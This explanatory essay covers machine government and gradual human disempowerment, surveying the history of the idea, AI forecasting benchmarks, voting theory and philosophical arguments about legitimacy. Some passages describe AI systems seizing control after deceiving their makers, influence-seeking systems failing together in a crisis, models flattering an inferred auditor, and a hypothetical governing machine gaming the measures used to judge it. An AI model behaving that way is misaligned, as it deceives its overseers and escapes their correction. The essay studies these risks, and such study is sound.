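# Government by machines and the gradual loss of human power

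## What would it mean for machines to govern, or for people to lose power gradually?

Government by machines is rule in which computer systems, rather than people, make public decisions or effectively settle them. Gradual disempowerment is the related idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without anybody seizing power, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work they now do there. Both ideas are older than today's AI. A French friar wrote about a "governing machine" in 1948, when almost no working computers existed, though the paper that worked out gradual disempowerment under that name appeared only in 2025.

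The idea of machines that reason better than people is more concrete in late 2026 than it was two years earlier. The strongest AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they can work in large teams. But developers still cannot reliably make them behave as intended, and skill at mathematics and programming may not carry over to governing.

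### A ladder of delegation

Machines could take over government gradually. For example, when a tenant loses a job and asks the local housing office for help with the rent, an official has to establish the tenant's income, check the rent, apply the rules and decide how much to pay. Computers can take part in this process at five levels, each leaving the official less to do.

1. The machine advises. An official reads the claim and decides it. A program points out that the income on the form does not match the tax record, or that similar households usually get a certain amount.
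2. The machine drafts. The program writes the whole decision letter, sum and reasons included, and the official corrects it and sends it. The official still decides, but now starts from a ready answer.
3. The machine decides, subject to sign-off. The program settles the claim, and an official approves the result with a click or stops it.
4. The machine decides alone. The letter reaches the tenant without any official having seen the case. A person looks at it only if the tenant appeals.
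5. The machine sets the rules. The program works out what counts as income, how much rent the benefit covers and who goes to the front of the queue, and it revises all this as rents and budgets change. Those used to be questions for a council or a parliament.

Delegation means letting a machine make a decision rather than advise on it. Formally, it begins when the machine takes over sign-off, but in practice it can begin while an official still signs. An official with two hundred drafts to send before lunch will not rework many of them, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. An office's place on the ladder therefore depends on what its staff do, not on its organisation chart. The top of the ladder also differs in kind from the rest. A country could automate decisions on every benefit claim and still govern itself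 as usual, provided its voters could change the benefit.

*Algorithmic governance* (Danaher, Hogan and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop of four stages: a system collects information, processes it, acts on it and learns from the result. Legal scholars describe people's role using a common shorthand borrowed from the military: in the loop, on the loop or off the loop. A housing officer who must approve each claim is in the loop. A supervisor who watches automatic decisions go out, and can halt them, is on the loop. When the machine decides alone, people are off the loop.

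The learning stage affects how easily the tenant can find out why the office refused a claim. Older programs follow rules that programmers wrote out in full, so the tenant can in principle see the rule. Many newer programs start with a method for learning and derive their own rules from large sets of data. Danaher and colleagues point out that this shift makes the system harder to see into, especially when the agency around it was already opaque.

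Algorithmic governance is the use of computer systems to make or shape public decisions, from benefit payments to legislation. The term covers even simple advice programs. Algocracy is a system of rule in which algorithms, rather than people, make or effectively settle those decisions. Danaher and colleagues use both terms for the same trend and call "algocracy" more provocative, but the distinction is useful because a state can have a great deal of algorithmic governance without being an algocracy.

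They require any such system to achieve its policy goal and to be legitimate. Normative legitimacy is the right to rule, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler has that right. A machine could have either without the other.

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users want, so it depends on whose wishes count. If the housing office asks for lower spending and the program finds grounds to refuse more claims, the program may be well aligned with the office without making the tenant any better off.

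### Losing power without a takeover

Much of the writing on catastrophic danger from AI concerns a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control, perhaps after a period of deceiving their makers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could instead lose power gradually. AI becomes the cheaper or better option in one role after another, from office work to companionship, and as it takes over these roles, people lose influence over the structures they live in. This doesn't require AI systems to plot or their abilities to leap forward.

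People could gradually lose power without anyone intending it. Suppose one city automates its housing claims because this saves money and gets payments to tenants sooner. Neighbouring cities follow, since their voters can compare tax bills. Experienced staff retire, and nobody trains successors because the job no longer exists. Ten years later, a new council wants to be more generous to families but finds that none of its staff understand the system well enough to change it safely. The council has lost control of housing policy, even though each step was sensible and most were probably popular.

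*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tells the same story on a larger scale. A financial firm deploys AI traders that beat human ones, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. These early adopters feel successful, not less powerful, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI systems and the share price falls, because the systems had the better strategy.

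Competition explains why people would hand over the work, but not why they would suffer for it, since a competent machine might serve them well. Kulveit and colleagues address this with a claim about societal systems, the large structures such as economies, cultures and states that shape collective outcomes. People steer these systems on purpose by voting and choosing what to buy (explicit alignment). The systems also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, so even an autocrat has some reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content (implicit alignment). Implicit alignment lasts only while the systems need people.

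The loss could stop at relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but still live well, perhaps better than ever, on investments or state payments. In absolute disempowerment, they also lose the means to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. A prosperous population might take a long time to notice its relative disempowerment.

80,000 Hours thinks this problem is important enough to recommend that more people work on it, but is very uncertain how likely it is. Advanced AI might help people solve it, if they avoid AI's other dangers. Some futures in which benevolent machines run everything could look like a utopia to the people living in them.

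### Where the ideas came from

On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* ran a review of *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar with an interest in logic. Almost no machine in the world could then be called a computer, and none in France could, as Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*. But machines could already predict an aircraft's path for anti-aircraft gunners, and would soon play chess. Dubarle suggested that a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, might one day gather information on markets and opinion, forecast what people would do and pick the most favourable policy.

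Dubarle based his argument on the mathematical theory of games, which was then new. If public life is a game with very many players, a state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of it, and could make anyone else choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan, without using violence. Dubarle saw a serious obstacle: people change the rules as they go along and so upset the forecast, as Gallup's pollsters had just learned in the American presidential election. Forecasts would stay stable only if the masses remained ignorant or agreed to leave decisions to a privileged few. Dubarle thought the resulting world would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

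The French text, which the campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted with its *Règne machinal* (2021), uses the conditional in the central passage, where the machine *would* give the state these privileges. The English version that Wiener quoted has *will* instead. Triclot reads the article as a dystopia and finds it ironic that its picture of the computer as an instrument for running organisations rationally became, without the dystopian element, one of the main ways the French understood the new machines.

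Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950 book he later revised. He wrote that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. The danger was that some people would use it to control the rest, or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had conceived them. He thought bureaus, armies and corporations were already machines of flesh and blood wherever they used people as cogs. This comes close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, except that Wiener's institutions still needed the people. His reassurance about the machines themselves was provisional, since it rested on what they could not yet do.

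In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which Wiener also cited but took less seriously. Turing's prediction could describe either a seizure of power or a gradual shift.

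The word "algocracy" arrived half a century later. *Technologically Coded Authority* (Aneesh, 2002) drew on 50 formal interviews, and about as many informal ones, with programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India. Companies were shedding middle managers, yet their workers were no freer, because control had moved into the software. Aneesh called this rule by code "algocracy" to distinguish it from bureaucracy, which rules through offices, and surveillance, which rules by watching. For example, a bank teller filling in a form on a screen cannot put the address where the phone number goes. Nobody has to forbid it, because the program offers no way to do it. Aneesh argued that such authority therefore does not need legitimacy as the sociologist Max Weber understood it, which depends on people accepting the rules. A tenant whose circumstances fit none of the boxes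 on an online claim form is in the same position as the teller, but has more at stake.

The idea of a slow loss of control also comes from the study of existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called sudden extinctions "bangs" and used "whimpers" for cases where a civilisation of humanity's successors evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until little or nothing of what people value remains. Bostrom counted a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, among the bangs. The whimper that worried Bostrom most came from evolutionary competition over a possibly very long time, and institutions played little part in it. But the paper established that a slow process can be as final as a sudden disaster, and that early choices may determine the outcome.

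Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could gradually lose control of companies, legislatures and police forces. Machine learning, the training of programs on data, makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, and other goals fall behind. For example, reported crimes are easy to count, unlike prevented ones, so a police force that judges itself by reported crimes may end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures while the figures improve. There may be no single moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The essay's second half describes a sudden loss of control, in which systems that seek influence for themselves behave well until some crisis, when many of them fail together and people cannot recover.

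Christiano offered both halves as a picture of what happens if AI alignment fails. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even to systems that do what their designers intend. This is the boldest part of their case, because it means that aligning AI systems would not be enough to keep people in power.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, a single abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and the displacement of workers weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks. The weakened society then collapses after a triggering event, perhaps a modest one. Gradual disempowerment does not require a collapse, and people might make their last consequential decision while the economy is growing quickly.

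### Two separate questions

We can ask whether machines could rightfully govern without knowing whether any state will ever try it. The answer depends on what gives a ruler authority, and on whether good results could make up for citizens losing their part in government. Whether people will gradually lose power, whether or not anyone decides that they should, is a question of prediction, and evidence from economics and history bears on it.

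Whether machines formally govern is a separate question from whether people lose power. A parliament could decide that only human officials may rule on housing claims, and find ten years later that those officials approve whatever a machine recommends. Another country might hand its housing policy to a machine by referendum, keep the power to take it back, and later use that power.

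## Would greater intelligence make a machine better at politics?

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to increase its housing benefit by a tenth. It has to predict how many families will keep their homes as a result, and how much of the money will go to landlords who raise the rent. It also has to choose between conflicting values, because the same money could pay for buses or lower taxes. Then tenants, landlords and taxpayers have to accept the result, including those it leaves worse off. Greater intelligence, meaning skill at reasoning and solving problems, helps most with the prediction. It helps less with the choice of values, and it can even make the result harder for people to accept.

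### Predicting what a policy will do

Machines already beat people at some difficult judgements that can be checked against a known answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that starts from a simulated patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and names a disease. On 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

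The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that they worked alone, while specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. But the machine's advantage did not depend on special engineering, since the general-purpose model GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. Outside medicine, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model matched and surpassed people in how few actions it needed on a test in which players have to work out how unfamiliar environments behave.

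A council's predictions are harder to check. The journal's cases had known diagnoses, but a city that raises its housing benefit never learns how rents would have changed otherwise. That makes it harder to train a machine on such questions and to show that it does better than the officials. People also react to policies, which is the obstacle Dubarle saw in 1948. Landlords who hear of the benefit increase may raise rents before it takes effect.

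Forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on future world events, give some idea of how much intelligence helps with prediction. Research reviewed in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) found that general intelligence predicts accuracy, but so do political knowledge, open-minded thinking, training in probability and working in a team. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out that language models, the programs behind chatbots, have the advantage of being able to take in material on thousands of topics and revise a forecast as soon as news arrives. It also notes that social systems are predictable only up to a limit, and that nobody knows where that limit is. If the best human forecasters are already close to it, a far more intelligent machine would predict rents and elections only slightly better than they do, but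 if they are well below it, the machine's advantage could be as large as it is in diagnosis.

Machines have done worse where experts disagree about the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. This resembles a policy choice because the payoff is uncertain and there is no known right answer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. Almost all the other models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were both among the leaders on general tests of how well models carry out tasks on their own.

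With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. A reader who commented on *TASTE* also objected that people and models alike had too little time, estimating that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal. And the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that four research communities went on to publish, and found that the models fell well short of the communities' taste. The models were better at finding the directions that researchers would take than at turning them into concrete approaches. Similarly, a city council can more easily see that housing needs attention than design a scheme that works.

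Public offices also need consistency. Two tenants in the same position should get the same answer, and a brilliant program that sometimes gets easy cases wrong will not ensure that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of the errors (73%) involved reading images, which matters less for a benefit claim than for a traffic camera. The test also overstates how often models fail in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*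 reports significant progress over the previous six months.

Ordinary office work is another weak point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A large part of politics is working out what people want, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says Astra struggles to work out what the user wanted. He credits it with very high intelligence, since it solves extremely hard problems, but very low wisdom.

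### Many voters or one model

A defender of democracy could accept that a machine predicts better than any single voter and still trust the electorate more. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a large group of mediocre judges can be right more often than one excellent judge. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of picking the correct one. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 it is right about 99.9% of the time, because chance errors matter less as the group grows.

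Now suppose that all 1,001 voters follow the same AI model, which is right 90% of the time. Each voter has become far more accurate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time, because when the model is wrong, everybody is wrong. Even if only 200 people follow the model and the other 801 still judge for themselves, the majority is right only about 90% of the time. When the model is wrong, those 801 have to supply all 501 votes needed for a correct majority, and on average only about 441 of them are right.

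Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Three copies of one model would still be right only about 90% of the time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, found that when one model was run through several services, the copies disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct models did. Even distinct models may share mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

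The theorem also overstates how reliable real electorates are. It assumes that voters judge independently, but they watch the same news and talk to one another. It also assumes that voters do better than chance. If each were right with probability 0.45, the majority of 1,001 would be wrong about 99.9% of the time. This could happen on a question where most people share a misconception, and a well-informed machine would then be the better guide. Finally, the theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a higher benefit will reduce evictions, even if nobody knows it yet, but there may not be one to whether fewer evictions are worth a higher tax.

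### Knowledge that no office has on file

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to doubt a clever planner. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs exists only in pieces, scattered among people who know their own circumstances. A caretaker knows which boiler is about to fail, and a landlord knows which tenant is thinking of leaving. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people often can't put it into words. Prices let others act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without knowing why. If Hayek was right, planners fail because they lack information, so making them more intelligent will not help much.

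Defenders of machine planning can reply that AI lets a planner know more. Payment records, sensors and conversations with chatbots capture much that used to stay in people's heads, and a language model can process far more of it than any ministry could. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could collect or process the data, but a weaker one to Hayek's later point that competition brings out facts nobody knew before. A landlord may not know what a flat is worth until somebody offers to rent it. People also have a reason to mislead whoever collects the data if their taxes or benefits depend on what they report.

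A machine also cannot safely fill the gaps by simulating the people it has not heard from. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models' answers with those of real survey respondents on eleven tests, and found that different models failed in different ways. A machine government could avoid much of Hayek's objection by leaving prices and markets alone and learning from them, as most human governments do. It would still have to find out what people need from services that have no price.

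### Choosing between values

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about what to do. For example, three councillors might agree on what each of three ways to use a sum of money would achieve, but disagree about which to choose.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rent support | New homes | Tax cut |
| Ben | New homes | Tax cut | Rent support |
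| Cleo | Tax cut | Rent support | New homes |

Ana and Cleo prefer rent support to new homes, so rent support wins that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer new homes to a tax cut, so new homes win by the same margin. Yet the tax cut beats rent support, because Ben and Cleo prefer it. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so whichever option the council picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

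A machine that knew all three rankings perfectly would be no better off, because there is no majority favourite. It could settle the matter by choosing the order of votes. If the council first compares rent support with new homes and then puts the winner against the tax cut, the tax cut wins. If it starts with new homes against the tax cut, rent support wins. A machine given the apparently clerical job of setting the agenda would therefore decide the outcome.

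The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without circles, whatever those people prefer. He also required that if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher, and that the collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that any rule meeting these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

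No amount of intelligence can overcome this, because the theorem limits which rules can exist, however well they are applied. But it does not show that collective choice is impossible or that all rules are equally bad. Many sets of preferences contain no circle. For example, if the councillors disagreed only about how much to spend, and each preferred sums closer to their own ideal, the middle councillor's ideal would defeat every alternative.

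The theorem also covers only rankings. If the councillors scored each option out of ten, a machine could add up the scores and avoid the circle. But this method assumes that Ana's ten means as much as Ben's, and it gives both a reason to exaggerate. A machine could also work out the consequences of every voting rule faster than any committee, which would be useful, but deciding which rule is fairest would still depend on values.

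Intelligence can still narrow disagreements, because some apparent conflicts of value rest on factual mistakes that a machine could find. In the research for *TASTE*, estimated agreement among the human experts was 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs, and 68% afterwards among judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues found that some of the disagreements came from real differences of opinion and others from misreading a proposal. Some philosophers also believe that there are moral truths, which a better reasoner might discover. But a machine could discover them without acting on them, and voters would have no easy way to tell a moral discovery from a programmed bias.

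Present models have political leanings on average, but these vary with who seems to be asking and how the question is put. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) analysed 30,990 responses from six models, and all six leaned left on all three questionnaires. Their answers shifted a great deal when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. The paper calls this sycophancy, or telling people what they seem to want to hear, and compares it to the way people adjust their answers to an interviewer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that most leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the results.

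A model's political leanings can also be adjusted. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) showed that researchers could steer models' political positions in several languages by intervening while the models ran. An operator could use this to correct a bias or introduce one. Human officials have leanings too, but in a city with a thousand officials these differ and partly offset one another. A city that relies on a single model has only one set of leanings, which the operator can change overnight.

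### Getting people to accept the result

A capable machine could do some parts of persuasion and compromise better than a politician. It could explain the new benefit to every resident in their own language, answer questions at any hour and search thousands of possible bargains for one that most groups would accept. For example, landlords might agree to a cap on rent increases if the city paid the benefit to them directly.

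The same flexibility can undermine trust. *Poli-Bias* (2026) asked seven models about international conflicts and found that a user's stated nationality changed the answers considerably, though rarely in a consistent direction. If a landlord and a tenant learn that the machine described the policy differently to each of them, both have reason to doubt it, even if neither description was false. Users also saw a leftward lean in many models' responses on American politics, though they preferred neutral answers, according to earlier research summarised in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025).

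People who lose a political argument often accept the result because they had a hearing, know whom to blame, and can try again at the next election. These reasons have little to do with the quality of the decision, and a more intelligent machine does not automatically provide them. It may also make it harder to argue back. A landlord who doubts the forecast behind a new benefit can question a councillor at a public meeting, but would struggle to challenge a machine whose reasoning even the councillors cannot follow.

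## Would a machine that governed better have a right to rule?

Suppose a machine overcame all these difficulties and advised a city on housing, transport and tax for ten years. By every measure the residents care about, its advice proved better than the council's own ideas. Its supporters now propose to abolish the council and let the machine decide. Its record gives residents a good reason to listen to it, but that does not oblige them to obey it.

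The right to rule has two parts, which the philosopher David Estlund calls legitimacy and authority. As Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund calls a state legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. A state has authority if its commands can create moral duties. A legitimate city may tow a badly parked car. If the city also has authority, its ban on parking there gave the driver a duty to obey. Many writers use "legitimacy" for both parts together.

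*Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2025) shows that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with accuracy, expertise and efficiency. Political scientists distinguish between legitimacy that comes from citizens' say (input), from the quality of the procedure (throughput) and from the quality of the results (output). The city's machine clearly gets good results, so the dispute is about whether those are enough to make its rule legitimate.

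### The case for obeying

On the instrumental view of democracy, elections are valuable because they tend to produce decent policies and remove bad rulers peacefully, so if something else does this better, it should replace them. Governments decide who goes to prison, who gets medical treatment and who keeps a home. If 300 families a year lose homes they would have kept under a machine, residents who insist on keeping an elected council are asking those families to lose their homes so that everyone else can keep a vote. In a city of 100,000 voters, one vote almost never changes the result, so a resident who loses it gives up very little control.

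The philosopher Jason Brennan made the best-known recent case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to jurors. If a jury convicted someone without listening to the evidence, it would be wrong to enforce the verdict, however fairly the court had picked the jurors. Electorates, like juries, impose their decisions on people who cannot escape them, so Brennan argues that those people have a right to competent decision-makers. Critics object that taking away someone's vote insults that person, but Brennan replies that it does so only because societies have made the vote a badge of status.

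One of Brennan's schemes already resembles government by computer. Everybody votes, takes a test of basic political knowledge and gives personal details such as income and age. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had been well informed, and the government follows the estimate. Brennan was writing about ignorant voters, not machines, but anyone who accepts the argument has little reason to prefer rule by well-informed people if a machine is more competent.

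The philosopher of law Joseph Raz offered a subtler argument, known as the "service conception". It holds that an authority has the right to direct people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by judging for themselves. For example, a landlord already has a duty to keep tenants safe in winter. If a machine orders the landlord to replace a boiler by October, and landlords who follow such orders have far fewer accidents than those who rely on their own judgement, then on this view the order is binding, even if the landlord doesn't understand how the machine picked that boiler.

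Such an order also replaces the landlord's own weighing of costs and risks. Raz called this an exclusionary reason, a reason to disregard certain other reasons. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* gives the example of a commissioner, whose role is a reason not to act out of favouritism in official business. A landlord who weighed the costs and risks again whenever an order was inconvenient would lose the benefit of having an authority.

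Raz's argument supports only a limited right to govern. The machine might have authority over most landlords but not over one who is a heating engineer. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. A city's residents might think the same about decisions that shape its character, like whether to close the centre to cars.

People also need a way to know whether the machine serves them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimacy for AI government, because it asks citizens to judge only a track record. Citizens can do this for a central bank, whose staff know more than they do but not incomparably more. A vastly more capable machine would change the city so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could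 also foresee and shape the measures people used to judge it. If residents counted court-ordered evictions, for example, it could lower the number by having landlords press tenants to leave before a hearing. Rost points out that the instrumental view has the same weakness, since it needs an independent check on results, and the machine alone may be able to tell whether the check measures the right thing.

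In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher judges governments by both their results and their procedures. He notes that somebody who cared only about results could defend treating witnesses cruelly if it produced more accurate verdicts, while somebody who cared only about procedure could defend a respectful process that reliably led to disaster.

### Why the expert is not automatically the boss

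Danaher sets out the argument for epistocracy in four steps. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them. Some people are better at recognising those outcomes. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if these people have all or most of the power. Therefore they should have it.

Estlund grants that some people know better than others, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A neighbour who knows a lot about nutrition may be correct about what you should eat for dinner, but has no right to order you to eat it.

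Estlund requires any ruler to have a justification that is acceptable from every qualified point of view. "Qualified" means roughly "reasonable", and without this restriction every fanatic would have a veto. He argues that rule by the educated fails this test because a reasonable person could suspect that educated people share some bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. The bias might come from class or race, or be one that nobody has identified yet. Democracy avoids this objection because it ranks nobody's judgement above anybody else's. Tossing a coin would avoid it too, but Estlund believes that democracy does better than chance. Democracy can therefore have authority without being the most accurate system possible.

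Rule by a machine with no interests of its own is harder for Estlund to reject than rule by an educated elite. The machine has no class, relatives or career to favour, and its rule places no citizen above another, because everyone loses the vote. The suspicion that makes rule by graduates objectionable therefore seems not to apply.

But the people who design and train the machine have interests. If they decide how it governs, then, as Danaher observes, the threat from machines becomes a threat from a human elite. The machine can also be biased without having interests of its own. It can pick up the prejudices of the people who wrote its training text, and today's models have political leanings that an operator can change. Estlund's objection requires only that a reasonable person could suspect such a bias, not that anyone prove it.

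Suppose auditors from every party have examined the machine for years and found nothing wrong. At some point it becomes unreasonable to deny that it governs better, just as it is unreasonable to deny that a calculator does sums better than most people. The machine would then seem to meet Estlund's requirement, at least on questions where everyone agrees what "better" means. His argument works well when a ruler's superiority is in dispute, but anyone who opposes a machine that undisputedly governs better needs another reason.

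One objection appeals to equality. A king's subjects may be equal to one another, but not to the king. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, just because he is a dictator. Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to freedom. Someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. On this view, a machine that nobody can hold in check dominates people even if it never harms them.

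A defender of machine rule can reply that only an agent can dominate people. A storm can ruin people without dominating them, and the same may be true of a machine that has no desires. This is plausible for a simple program that follows fixed rules, but less so for one that sets its own intermediate goals, responds to opposition and revises its orders. If people control the machine, they dominate those it governs.

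### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher's own argument doesn't depend on whether the machine has interests. He is less concerned with hiddenness, the secret collection of people's data, than with opacity, which means that people cannot follow the reasoning behind decisions. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
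2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The premise about participation and understanding rests on respect for citizens as moral equals. Danaher requires that people understand more than a system's general purpose, though not every line of code. If the state uses a program to pick people for tax audits, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that lead it to pick someone, not just be told that it finds likely evaders.

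To support the claim that machines reduce both, Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse. People used to store books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, which is more efficient, but workers cannot find anything without its directions. They understand why the system exists but cannot follow how it works, and they could not run the warehouse without it. Danaher fears that government could go the same way, with officials adopting one useful system after another.

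Danaher gives three reasons why it would be difficult for governments to insist on programs that people can understand. Companies and agencies keep their programs secret, to protect trade secrets or stop people gaming them. Programs that learn their own rules from data often cannot show why they reached a result. And each new program depends on many older ones, so someone who understood the new one might still not understand the whole. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that many public systems use simpler methods, such as decision trees, whose steps a person can read, and that researchers have promising ways to explain particular results even from complex models.

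If the threat is real, people could resist it by refusing or dismantling the systems. Danaher doubts that they could do this everywhere, because the technology is part of daily life and often goes unnoticed. He also doubts that they should, because the systems can be useful. For example, an understaffed tax office that uses algorithms to find evasion can help pay for better public services. He takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, and that the privileged majority may dislike it for that reason. Programs can copy those prejudices, but careful designers may be able to reduce them.

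The alternative is accommodation: keep the systems, and find ways for people to take part and understand. Danaher considers four ways.

| Proposal | How it would help | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person can check or overturn the result | Reviewers may not understand the system, and if only experts do, the experts rule |
| Enhancing people's minds | Drugs or implants help citizens follow complex decisions | Modest gains would not be enough, and access might be unequal |
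| Watching the watchers | Citizens record officials and gather their own evidence | More recordings do not explain an algorithm's reasoning |
| Partnership with machines | Each citizen has an AI assistant, or even merges with one | People may defer to the assistant, and merging is speculative |

Of the proposals, the assistant has changed most since 2016, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain an official letter. This helps with the understanding that Danaher thought people were losing. He worried, though, that people would depend on whoever built the assistant, and that they might follow good advice without understanding it. He cited chess teams of people and computers, in which strong human players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. If politics worked the same way, citizens who interfered least would get the best results.

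Danaher concludes that it might work to allow by law only systems that the ablest people could understand, while using enhancement to bring more citizens up to that level. He is pessimistic about achieving this in time, and accepts that people may have to give up some understanding to get better or fairer decisions.

### How much understanding do rulers owe?

*Legitimacy and automated decisions* (Chomanski 2022) develops Danaher's concern about opacity by comparing it to a public consultation held where people can arrive only by helicopter. Everyone may attend, but the town can hardly claim that it consulted the poor. Similarly, a government may publish an algorithm that takes years of training to understand, and the people most affected by welfare or child-protection programs are often those least able to afford that training. Chomanski therefore thinks that a government has to justify opacity,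 especially when the burden of understanding falls on disadvantaged people. But if legitimacy requires citizens to understand how the state decides, the legitimacy of existing governments is in doubt too.

But Chomanski asks what the machine would replace, and imagines a queen who judges criminal cases and whose mood and ambitions affect her verdicts. A sage who never explains herself starts to advise the queen, and independent auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. They then find that the sage is more accurate alone than with the queen, so the queen defers to her whenever they disagree. We would accept a queen who became equally accurate through experience she could not put into words, so Chomanski asks why we should not accept the sage.

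Chomanski adds that human reasons are less open than they look. In research on bail hearings, judges said they weighed many considerations but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Voters have little incentive to study how the state works, since one vote rarely changes anything. If citizens already live under decisions they don't understand, made by officials who misdescribe their own reasons, they may lose little by accepting a more accurate machine.

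This is a strong argument for using machines in decisions such as bail or tax audits, but the sage's verdicts are easier to check than a governing machine's policy choices would be. The story's trustworthy auditors can confirm a verdict because a defendant is either guilty or not. No auditor can establish in the same way that a city should have spent its money on buses instead of rent support. The queen also keeps her throne and could stop deferring to the sage if the sage became unreliable.

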